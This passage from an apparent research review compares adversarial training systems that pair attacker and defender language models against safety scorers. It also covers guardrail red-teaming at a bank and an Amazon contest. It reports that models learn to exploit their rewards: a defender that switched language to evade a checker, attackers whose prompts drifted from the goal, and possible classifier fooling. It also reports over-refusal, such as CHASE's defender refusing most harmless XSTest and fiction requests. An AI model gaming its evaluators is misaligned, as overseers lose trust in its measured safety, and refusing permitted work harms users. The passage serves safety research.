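DACE greatly reduced the ASR by every measure, but its ASR was almost four times as high with either outside scorer as with the scorer used to train it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the ranking of the systems holds up even though the absolute levels do not. The ranking is the same in all three columns of this table, but DACE's lead over MAGIC varies from 13 points with Qwen3Guard and 21 with WildGuard to only half a point with GPT-4o. Sampling error could easily produce a half-point lead.

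The low figure from Qwen3Guard could mean that the defender had learned to exploit it. To test whether the method depended on this classifier, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with WildGuard as the reward. Qwen3Guard then gave an ASR of 7.4%, almost as low as for the defender trained with Qwen3Guard as the reward. Exploitation specific to Qwen3Guard should have produced a larger difference, so Qwen3Guard is probably more lenient than the other two scorers towards answers from a well-trained defender. But the two classifiers might share weaknesses, in which case a defender that learned to fool one would also fool the other.

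Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o detects small amounts of harm that a binary classifier passes. On 320 plain HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o gave nearly the same ASR before training (25.0% and 25.6%) but not after it (0.9% and 12.2%). A second GPT-4o set-up in the same paper gave 40.5% before training and 6.2% after, so its gap with Qwen3Guard shrank from 15.5 points to 5.3. The measured ASR therefore depends on how GPT-4o grades as well as on the choice of GPT-4o as the scorer.

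The check on Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. For the untrained model, 10 of the 11 figures are identical to three decimal places under Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Two classifiers are unlikely to agree so closely by chance, so one classifier's results may appear in both tables.

DACE's gains also held against attacks that searched for weaknesses in the trained defender. With GPT-4o as the scorer, PAIR's ASR fell from 44.4% to 17.8% and AutoDAN-Turbo's fell from 75.0% to 42.8%, while XSTest compliance stayed at 90.4%. Three training runs gave WildJailbreak ASRs between 6.2% and 7.6% with Qwen3Guard as the scorer, so random variation between training runs explains little of the improvement.

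The attacker learned more than how to raise Qwen3Guard's scores. Yu and colleagues used the attacker to write AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts against Claude Opus 4.8, which was not used in training. GPT-4o judged the attacks successful on 15.0% of requests, compared with 6.9% when an untrained model wrote the prompts.

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) rewards the attacker with the probability of harm that the classifier Llama Guard 2 assigns, but gives the defender no reward. The researchers periodically fine-tune the target to refuse the prompts that have succeeded so far, then restart the attacker from its original weights. Old attacks stop earning rewards, so the new attacker has to find others. At the end, the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the target on 1,024 of the collected prompts, each paired with a refusal.

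The defender in this system can't learn to fool the classifier with its answers, because the classifier's scores never reward them. But the classifier's mistakes still affect which prompts the defender trains on, and each false positive can add a prompt that the defender learns to refuse needlessly. One of the published attacks asks whether it is wrong to dislike someone of another race, a question that has a good, harmless answer.

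Across four targets, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 39.6% to 99.7%. But Llama Guard 2 was also the final scorer, and a model that refused everything would probably score close to 100%. Yun and colleagues found no overall loss on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests provide little information about refusals. In the Self-RedTeam paper's tests, a defence called LLM-LAT removed nearly all harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but the model's compliance with harmless requests in XSTest fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

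Yun and colleagues also replaced Llama Guard 2 with another classifier, HarmAug-Guard, and reported that 87.35% of the attacker's prompts drew harmful answers. The same figure, with the same margin of error, appears in their comparison of attacker models, so one of the two may be a copying error. This test measured the attacker, so it does not confirm the defender's gains.

### LLM judges as the reward

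*Learning to Attack and Defend* describes AdvGRPO, the Microsoft system in which GPT-4.1 gives answers whole-number grades from 0 to 10 for fulfilling the attacker's goal (a), harm (c) and detail (d). The attacker's reward is

a(c + d) / 200

An answer with grades of 8, 5 and 7 scores 8 × (5 + 7) / 200 = 0.48. The attacker earns 0.48 and the defender earns 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. A refusal scores zero because it does nothing towards the goal.

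The system adds the grades for harm and detail together, so an answer can score well without being harmful. An attacker could earn 0.5, half the maximum reward, with a thorough but harmless answer that the judge graded 10 for the goal, 0 for harm and 10 for detail. The system ends a multi-turn attack early as a success only if the score is above 0.9. With whole-number grades, that requires a 10 for the goal and at least 19 of the 20 points for harm and detail.

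On harmless requests, the defender earns ad/100, which rewards relevant and detailed answers. The attacker's prompt gets a separate grade for staying on the goal, following its assigned strategy and being coherent.

The researchers added fixed rules to catch two tricks. An attacker's prompt gets a grade of zero if it contains features such as numbered lists or code blocks, which suggest that the attacker is answering the harmful request itself. The defender gets zero reward if the request is in English but more than 30% of the letters in the answer are non-Latin. Without this rule, the defender might evade the judge by changing language, much as the model trained by Egashira and colleagues switched to Chinese to get around a faulty checker.

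The final evaluation used the classifiers recommended for each benchmark, so the reward and the reported results came from different kinds of scorer. With Qwen2.5 7B as both attacker and defender, the ASR fell from 18.8% to 8.1% on HarmBench, from 85.9% to 31.7% on WildJailbreak and from 39.3% to 25.7% on DAN. XSTest compliance stayed at 95.6%. Training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker lowered the three ASRs further, to 4.7%, 21.2% and 24.0%, but compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts fell from 99.2% to 88.8%.

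The paper concludes that AdvGame's defender was safer than AdvGRPO's on WildJailbreak and DAN. But its figures for AdvGame come from tests scored by GPT-4o, so the two defenders were not measured on the same scale. Before training, the same model had a HarmBench ASR of 31.6% when GPT-4o scored its answers and 18.8% in AdvGRPO's tests.

All of AdvGRPO's training runs were stable, although it uses GRPO with point-wise grades, a combination that Paulus and colleagues found unstable. AdvGRPO normalises each reward within its group before adding the rewards together, so a reward with a small spread still affects the total. When the researchers added the raw rewards instead, the average WildJailbreak ASR over three runs rose from 21.8% to 30.4%, and its standard deviation rose from 5.4 to 14.9 points. GRPO can therefore be stable with point-wise judging, although a stronger judge may also have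 helped.

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) combines StrongREJECT with a second judge that grades from 0 to 1 how well the answer fulfils the original request. The attacker's reward is the StrongREJECT score multiplied by this grade, so an answer with a StrongREJECT score of 0.875 and a grade of 0.2 receives 0.175. The second judge is meant to stop the attacker from raising its score by rewriting a harmful request into a harmless one that the target will answer.

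Three of the researchers checked the intent judge on 100 exchanges. Its grades correlated at 0.84 with the average of theirs and differed from it by 0.17 on average. This is fairly good, given that the kappas between pairs of annotators were only 0.47 to 0.70. But the exchanges were ordinary model outputs, human-written answers and synthetic ones, so the check does not show whether the judge stayed accurate on the answers that a trained attacker learned to draw out.

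The defender started as Llama 3.1 8B. In the first stage, it received a reward of 0 for complying and 0.55 to 1 for refusing, depending on how an LLM judge rated the refusal. This raised its refusal rate on the attacker's prompts from 0% to 48%. The gain stopped there partly because the model tended to refuse every time or comply every time, so the responses within a group differed too little for it to learn much from them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its best refusals and an equal number of harmless examples.

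The average StrongREJECT score across five other attack methods and two sets of requests fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a drop of 43%. When Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the training with prompts from PAIR instead of their own attacker, the drop was 29%. The trained attacker therefore seems to have supplied more useful training data, but StrongREJECT was both part of the reward and the final measure.

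A separate Llama 3 70B judge found no successes among direct harmful requests or ready-made PAIR and GCG attacks, but rated 27.8% of handwritten role-play attacks as successful. These results provide an independent check on the final level of safety, but not on how much training improved it, because Llama may already have refused many of these prompts before adversarial training.

Training also made the defender refuse many harmless requests. It answered all 100 prompts in one test of harmless requests, but these came from Alpaca, the same dataset as its harmless training examples. On XSTest it answered only 44.4% of harmless requests, and just 8% of those set in games or fiction. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fictional requests is partly justified because so many jailbreaks use fiction, though a developer of a writing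 assistant would probably disagree.

### Repairing the reward

A scorer that checks only for harm can reward an attacker for drawing out harmful answers that have drifted away from the original request. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*. They used Qwen3Guard, which gave the attacker 0 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a controversial one and 1 for an unsafe one, and the attacker learned to earn high rewards with answers that had drifted in this way.

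Their remedy is a similarity gate, a program that compares the attack prompt with the original request and sets the reward to zero if the similarity is below a threshold. An attack that passes the gate and draws an unsafe answer earns 1. Earlier systems compared the request with the target's answer instead, so they had to run the target even on prompts that had already drifted from it. Checking the prompt first avoids those calls.

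The gate never reads the answer, so a prompt can stay close to the request and still draw an unsafe answer about something else. A well-disguised prompt may also earn no reward because it looks too different from the request. The intent judge in CHASE avoids the first problem by reading the answer, but it needs an answer from the target and another call to a judge.

The defender needed a repair too. Zhang and colleagues leave the target unchanged and train a small helper model to write a safety message that goes in front of each prompt. If the only reward were for safe answers, the helper could write the same refusal message every time. They therefore added mathematics questions, for which a correct answer earns

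0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − length / maximum length)

and a wrong one earns nothing. A correct answer of a quarter of the maximum length earns 0.95. This stops the helper from refusing everything, but mathematics questions rarely look dangerous. A helper that refused every harmless question about medicines or weapons would lose nothing.

The helper can also filter prompts before they reach the target, and it stopped 99.6% of attacks this way, about 14% better than Qwen3Guard. The helper was trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts, and it probably did better as a filter because Qwen3Guard could use the target's answers when it supplied the rewards, while a filter receives only the prompt. Qwen3Guard was also the final scorer, so any harmful answers it always misses would not lower the 99.6%.

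*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) addresses two other faults in a classifier's scores. Its attacker learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, as in the 2024 method of Lee, Kim and colleagues. The training compares prompts in pairs. If one prompt scores 0.8 and the other 0.2, the attacker should write the first four times as often. Only the ratio matters, so halving every score would train the same attacker.

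The first fault is that toxicity classifiers score gibberish at around 0.2 to 0.3. In the basic version of the method, the attacker would write a given gibberish prompt that scores 0.25 a quarter as often as a given perfect attack. There are far more possible gibberish prompts than readable attacks, so gibberish could make up most of the attacker's output. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an ordinary language model to find the least likely words in each prompt, and set the reward to zero if the average log-probability of those words is too low. Averaging over only the least likely words prevents a fluent passage from hiding a garbled one.

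The second fault is random variation in the scores. The researchers ignore any pair of prompts whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold. Rewards of 0.020 and 0.022 differ by about 0.1 on this scale, while rewards of 0.02 and 0.8 differ by 3.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove only the first pair. This filter addresses the same problem as the "illusory advantage" in GRPO, where tiny differences in score lead to large updates.

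With these changes, the attacker reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 92% and found 134 distinct attacks, compared with 17 for the earlier method. Kwon and colleagues report that the attacks also transferred to other targets and other classifiers. But neither repair would catch a fluent prompt if the classifier always scored the resulting refusal at 0.8. The prompt would pass the fluency check, and its high score would stand out in every comparison.

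DACE protects its defender against isolated wrong verdicts in a similar way. For every past attack it keeps, the system counts successes (s) and failures (f), and estimates the threat as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack enters with one success, so its estimated success rate is 2/3. One safe verdict lowers this to 1/2, and a second lowers it to 2/5, which is below the 0.45 threshold for dropping an attack. Older counts lose 10% of their weight each round, which makes the system retest attacks it has not tried recently. These rules protect against a lucky refusal or a random scoring error. However, if the defender has found a kind of harmful answer that Qwen3Guard always misses, both verdicts will be wrong and the system will drop an attack that still works.

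Yu and colleagues also audited the bonus for filling empty cells. The attacker declares which cell its prompt belongs to, so it could get a higher reward by mislabelling the prompt. A separate classifier relabelled 4,000 prompts at each of three points in training, and its labels matched the attacker's on 94% to 96% of them, with no downward trend. The researchers kept this classifier out of the reward so that the attacker could not learn to fool it.

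### What the systems have in common

The table gives results from a scorer outside training where the papers report a gain measured by one.

| System | Training scorer | Final scorer | Reported gain | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | WildGuard (classifier) | HarmBench classifier | PAIR ASR down from 30.5% to 18.5% | XSTest compliance 94.8% before, 96.0% after |
| DACE | Qwen3Guard (classifier) | GPT-4o | PAIR ASR down from 44.4% to 17.8% | XSTest compliance 90.4% before and after |
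| Active Attacks | Llama Guard 2 (classifier) | Llama Guard 2 | Failed attacks up from 39.6% to 99.7% | General ability tests only |
| Stable-GFlowNet | Toxicity classifier | Toxicity classifier | Distinct attacks up from 17 to 134 | Does not apply to an attacker |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3Guard (classifier) | Qwen3Guard | 99.6% of attacks blocked | General ability tests only |
| AdvGRPO | GPT-4.1 (judge) | HarmBench classifier | HarmBench ASR down from 18.8% to 8.1% | XSTest compliance 95.6% before and after |
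| CHASE | StrongREJECT and an intent judge | StrongREJECT | Average score down from 0.479 to 0.272 | XSTest compliance 44.4% after |

The results do not show that either kind of scorer is better. Self-RedTeam and DACE, trained with classifiers, and AdvGRPO, trained with a judge, all made their defenders safer, as measured by scorers not used in their training. Unsafe responses fell by about 40% to 60%, but the attacks and final scorers differ too much to rank the systems by these figures.

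Active Attacks and the system by Zhang and colleagues each stopped more than 99% of attacks, but in both cases the scorer used in training also measured the final result. DACE's defender had an attack success rate of zero on one set of adversarial prompts with Qwen3Guard as the scorer, but 3.0% with WildGuard and 17.8% with GPT-4o. CHASE's defender resisted every direct request and every ready-made PAIR and GCG attack according to a separate judge, but none of those attacks had been adapted to that defender. A developer therefore needs to check a result close to 100% with a held-out scorer before relying on it.

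Over-refusal seems to depend more on the prompts used in training than on the kind of scorer. Self-RedTeam, DACE and AdvGRPO all trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and rewarded the defender for answering the harmless ones. Starting from Qwen2.5 7B, each kept XSTest compliance above 90% in its developers' own tests. CHASE used no harmless prompts in its reinforcement-learning stage, and its defender refused more than half of XSTest. However, AdvGame's developers measured 82.8% for Self-RedTeam, so other groups may not reproduce the results behind this pattern.

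## Evidence from a bank's guardrails and a red-teaming competition

Outside research benchmarks, developers need a scorer that fits their own definition of harm, their budget and the labels they have. Researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia needed one when they attacked financial-services guardrails, which screen what users ask a model and what it answers. A university team from Lisbon needed one for a contest run by Amazon.

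### The bank's training loop

The bank's study, *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, dates from 2026. Its attacker is an open 20-billion-parameter model that someone had altered to refuse less often. It trains for 50 rounds, each with four steps:

1. A goal generator produces four attack goals, each with a criterion for success.
2. The attacker writes 12 attacks on each goal.
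3. The guarded system responds, and a scorer grades how well it complied with its policy, from 0 to 1. A grade below 0.25 counts as a successful attack.
4. The attacker earns 1 minus the grade, and training compares the 12 attacks on each goal with one another.

The scorer depends on the goal. A text-matching program checks whether the system has leaked its hidden prompt, while an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, grades policy violations. If the judge's output is unreadable, the loop leaves that attack out of the update.

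The researchers also changed the formula for the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.1)

The added 0.1 limits the "illusory advantage" that GRPO gives to tiny differences in score. If 11 attacks score 0 and the twelfth scores 0.01, the added 0.1 cuts the twelfth's advantage from +3.3 to +0.09. If the twelfth instead succeeds and scores 1, its advantage is still +2.4.

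When the researchers checked early results by hand, they found that the rewards overstated the number of real successes. Some attacks had left out something essential. For example, an attacker may have to hide a particular phone number from a program that detects personal data. If the attacker changes a digit, the text no longer contains that number, so the detector has not missed it. On 800 of the attacker's texts, Opus and Jev (the commercial yes/no model that Lee, Moon and colleagues used as a reward) judged whether the required value was present with balanced accuracies of 96.8% and 97.3%, too close to rank them.

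In other cases, Opus counted an attack as a success even though the system had misbehaved in a different way from the one the goal specified. These errors are harder to catch because finding them requires a judgment about the response.

### Training a classifier on the judge's verdicts

The researchers tested whether cheaper scorers could reproduce Opus's logged verdicts. They used decision models, which return a choice or a probability without writing text. They trained one of these, the 421-million-parameter Laya, on 48,538 turns that Opus had scored, chose its cutoff on another 5,959 and tested it on 6,038 more. Its agreement with Opus rose from 52.7% to 92.3%.

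The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's precision, recall and agreement figures.

| Decision model | Agreement with Opus | Recall | False positive rate (derived) | Turns that Opus counted as successes (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, before training | 52.7% | 66.5% | 51% | 21% |
| Laya, after training | 92.3% | 84.0% | 5% | 21% |
| Jev | 80.3% | 66.5% | 1% | 58% |
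| CLM-8B | 69.3% | 90.0% | 57% | 56% |

Opus labeled only about 21% of Laya's test turns as successes, so a scorer that labeled every attack a failure would have agreed with Opus about 79% of the time. The trained Laya agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time, about 13 points more. Agreement may be lower on attacks from a new training run, because the held-out attacks could come from the same runs as the training examples.

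Jev seems to agree with Opus less often than the trained Laya does, but the derived shares suggest that the two scored different mixes of turns. With the same error rates on Laya's mix, Jev would have agreed with Opus about 92% of the time. Jev had not been trained on Opus's verdicts and received only the policy text, the attack and the reply. Training therefore brought Laya, a small local model, to roughly the level of Jev, a hosted one.

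### Why agreement with a judge is not correctness

When two yes/no scorers disagree, exactly one of them is right. Laya disagreed with Opus on 7.7% of turns, so their accuracies differ by at most 7.7 percentage points. If Opus was right 90% of the time, Laya was right between 82.3% and 97.7% of the time. A scorer that corrected Opus's mistakes would agree with it less often than a perfect copy that repeated them.

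To find such mistakes, the researchers looked for attacks that Opus had counted as successes but where its explanation suggested that the system had failed in some other way. In their made-up example, the attack aims to get a cake recipe, and the reply gives away someone's email address and phone number but no recipe. One researcher reviewed 274 of these cases and confirmed that every attack had missed its goal. Jev rejected 223 of them, or 81%. General strictness doesn't explain this result, because Jev rejected only about a third of the successes that Opus had credited in the main comparison.

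This is good evidence that a decision model can correct some of a judge's errors, but only one person reviewed the cases, and the selection left out any mistake that Opus had explained convincingly. The 274 cases also don't show how common such mistakes are. The study gives no result on these cases for the trained Laya, which is a significant gap because Laya may have learned the same mistakes from Opus's verdicts.

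The researchers never replaced Opus during training. An attacker rewarded by Laya or Jev might learn more about the intended goals, or it might find weaknesses that the old attacks would not reveal because they were written to score well with Opus.

### Judges in the Amazon competition

Amazon's contest had a more independent final measurement. In *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), five university teams built attackers and five built defenders. The defenders were coding assistants based on an 8-billion-parameter Amazon model. Each attacker held 200 conversations of up to five prompts with each defender. A program checked the defender's Python code for security flaws. If it found none, three cybersecurity experts decided by majority vote whether the defender had helped with malicious activity.

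Each tournament had 5,000 conversations, and the cost of human labelling was one reason for not holding more. LLM judges helped to score the defenders' usefulness on harmless requests, which counted heavily:

defender's score = share of attacks resisted × (usefulness / 100)⁴

A defender could not win by refusing everything, because its final score also depended on usefulness. In the first tournament, one defender resisted 87.1% of attacks but scored only 74.7 on usefulness, so its final score was 27.1%.

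The attackers also needed scorers, to decide what to try next. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists one attacking team, RedTWIZ from NOVA University of Lisbon, among the runners-up. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) explain in *RedTWIZ* that the team's system used practice conversations that didn't count in the competition to learn which types of attack worked on each defender, then used those types more often. A false positive from its scorer could therefore lead it to repeat an ineffective attack in many later conversations.

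The team tested several scorers for malicious code on a random tenth of about 1,440 labelled conversations. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Scorer for malicious code | Precision | Recall | False positive rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.625 | 0.988 | 88% |
| CodeBERT, a small fine-tuned classifier | 0.750 | 0.941 | 48% |
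| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.882 | 0.750 | 14% |

The prompted judge caught nearly every harmful conversation because it flagged nearly everything. About 60% of the conversations were harmful, so a scorer that flagged every conversation would have had a precision of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75, close to the judge's F1 of 0.765. CodeBERT had the best F1, 0.835, but the team chose the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model for its precision.

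At the same error rates, that precision would fall to about 37% if attacks succeeded in only 10% of conversations. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage in the test because their training data came from the same practice rounds and tournaments as the test data.

For malicious explanations, the team had only 181 positive examples among 1,605 conversations and used prompted judges alone. They chose Llama 3.3 70B, which had a precision of 0.846 and a recall of 0.669 on a balanced test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly more precise (0.860) but caught only 27% of the harmful conversations, and the contest's rules barred closed models during matches.

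The same Llama model flagged too many code conversations (94%, when about 60% were harmful) and too few explanations (40%, when half were harmful). The contest's rule for code may partly explain the difference. It counted any code given in response to a malicious request as harmful, even if the code itself was harmless, so a judge that classified most requests as malicious would flag most conversations that contained code.

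In Gao's audit, prompted judges missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers. A developer therefore cannot predict whether a scorer will flag too much or too little just from knowing that it is a prompted judge. A judge's instructions can matter more than its model. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had seven scorers label 563,216 answers. Two of the scorers were Claude Haiku 4.5 with different grading instructions, and the kappa between them was 0.03, barely better than chance.

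### Changing the scorer within one search

RedTWIZ also included a multi-turn version of Ferret, Pala and colleagues' grid search. Horal and colleagues ran it with three trained classifiers as scorers, so the experiment does not compare classifiers with judges. They then sent the resulting attacks to Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) across these three models, calculated from the published results.

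| Model that rewrote attacks; target during the search | Llama Guard | Small fine-tuned classifier | Fine-tuned 8B classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B; Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 54% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3; Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | – | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | – | 75% |

The fine-tuned 8B classifier beat Llama Guard in all three comparisons, by 1 to 7 points. But it was also one of the team's tournament judges, which did the final scoring, so in the last column the scorer that guided the search also graded the results.

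The small classifier offers a partial check on how much this mattered. It was trained on the contest's definition of harm but was not one of the final judges, and it too beat Llama Guard, by 3 points. Against the 8B classifier, it won one comparison and lost the other. This suggests that training on the contest's definition accounts for some of the gain over Llama Guard, although the two fine-tuned classifiers were trained on the same labels and may make the same mistakes. Replacing Mistral with DeepSeek as the model that rewrote the attacks raised the ASR by 15 to 19 points, far more than any change of scorer did.

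Another part of RedTWIZ kept the training scorer and the final judges separate. The team trained a small network to steer an attacker, with this reward from the HarmBench classifier:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Y − N)/10))

Y and N are the classifier's raw scores for "yes" and "no". Dividing their difference by 10 keeps the reward from approaching its maximum of 1 too early. If Y exceeds N by 5 in one answer and by 10 in another, the rewards are 0.62 and 0.73. Without the division, both would be above 0.99, and the attacker would get almost no extra reward for the better attack. The average ASR across four models, as scored by the team's own judges, rose from 61% to 65%, a small gain that self-grading cannot explain.

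### Speed and cost

The bank's study did not time Laya and Opus on the same task, so the gap between their median times, 27 milliseconds for Laya and 3.6 seconds for Opus, is not a direct measure of the trained classifier's speed advantage. Laya was scoring policy violations, a task on which CLM-8B took 0.4 seconds, about 15 times as long. Opus was checking whether a text contained a given piece of personal data, which took Jev 0.18 seconds, a twentieth of Opus's time.

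Even at 3.6 seconds each, judging all 2,400 attacks in a full run one after another would take 2.4 hours, and parallel calls would shorten that. Speed alone is therefore a weak reason to replace the judge at this scale, though it matters more in a search that makes thousands of attempts per request. A hosted decision model can also be cheaper. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, so 2,400 verdicts of 1,000 tokens each would cost about 10 cents.

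Classifiers differ greatly in speed. Jeon and colleagues timed three on the same machine, which cost $22 an hour. The smallest, with 150 million parameters, took 3.6 milliseconds per conversation when it processed eight at a time, while the largest, Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, took 718. At those speeds, a million verdicts would cost about $25 with the smallest and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4. Much of Llama Guard 4's slowness probably came from the set-up, because *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports only 50 to 90 milliseconds for classifiers of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card.

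*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of how well models refuse unsafe requests, comes closest to a matched comparison. It used the same models as prompted judges and as fine-tuned classifiers, and measured their agreement with people on 4,400 answers. The times are for scoring one set of 440 answers.

| Model | Prompted: kappa | Prompted: time | Fine-tuned: kappa | Fine-tuned: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
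| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 12 s | 0.81 | 10 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 18 s | 0.81 | 11 s |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 100 s | 0.83 | 52 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.53 | 165 s | 0.84 | 112 s |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 260 s | – | – |

Fine-tuning made the models at most about twice as fast, and model size and the amount of text a scorer writes affected speed more. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first, a pass took 1,200 seconds instead of 260, and its kappa fell to 0.75. The GPT models' times depend on OpenAI's servers, so they are not strictly comparable with the times for models the researchers ran themselves.

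### How many labels each kind needs

In *SORRY-Bench*, fine-tuning on only 2,640 human labels was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to do slightly better than a prompted GPT-4o. The training set included answers to every request in the test set, though from other models, so the gain might be smaller on new requests. All the models are old, and a current prompted judge would probably do better than GPT-4o.

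Classifiers trained on labels made for another purpose did much worse on the same test. The HarmBench classifier had a kappa of 0.53, and Llama Guard 2 had 0.39. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, because *SORRY-Bench* counts any substantial help with a request as a failure to refuse. A developer with an unusual definition of harm may have to collect new labels even when good classifiers exist.

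OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that reasons from whatever written policy a developer supplies. According to the report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the model when a harm is new or changing, or when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier. Horal and colleagues had only 181 malicious explanations, but they did not try fine-tuning on them, so their results do not show that 181 was too few.

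A judge can supply the labels instead, as Opus did for the bank. Logs from earlier training runs contained Opus's verdicts, so the researchers could train Laya without paying anyone to label the turns. Jeon and colleagues used a majority vote of seven scorers, then discarded the 45% of answers where the vote was too close. This made the labels more consistent but removed the borderline answers, which are the hardest to score.

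A developer can use a prompted judge without labelled data, but needs some to check its accuracy. On the code conversations, RedTWIZ's prompted judge would have given an ASR of 94% when the true rate was about 60%. The team needed only about 140 labelled conversations to discover this.
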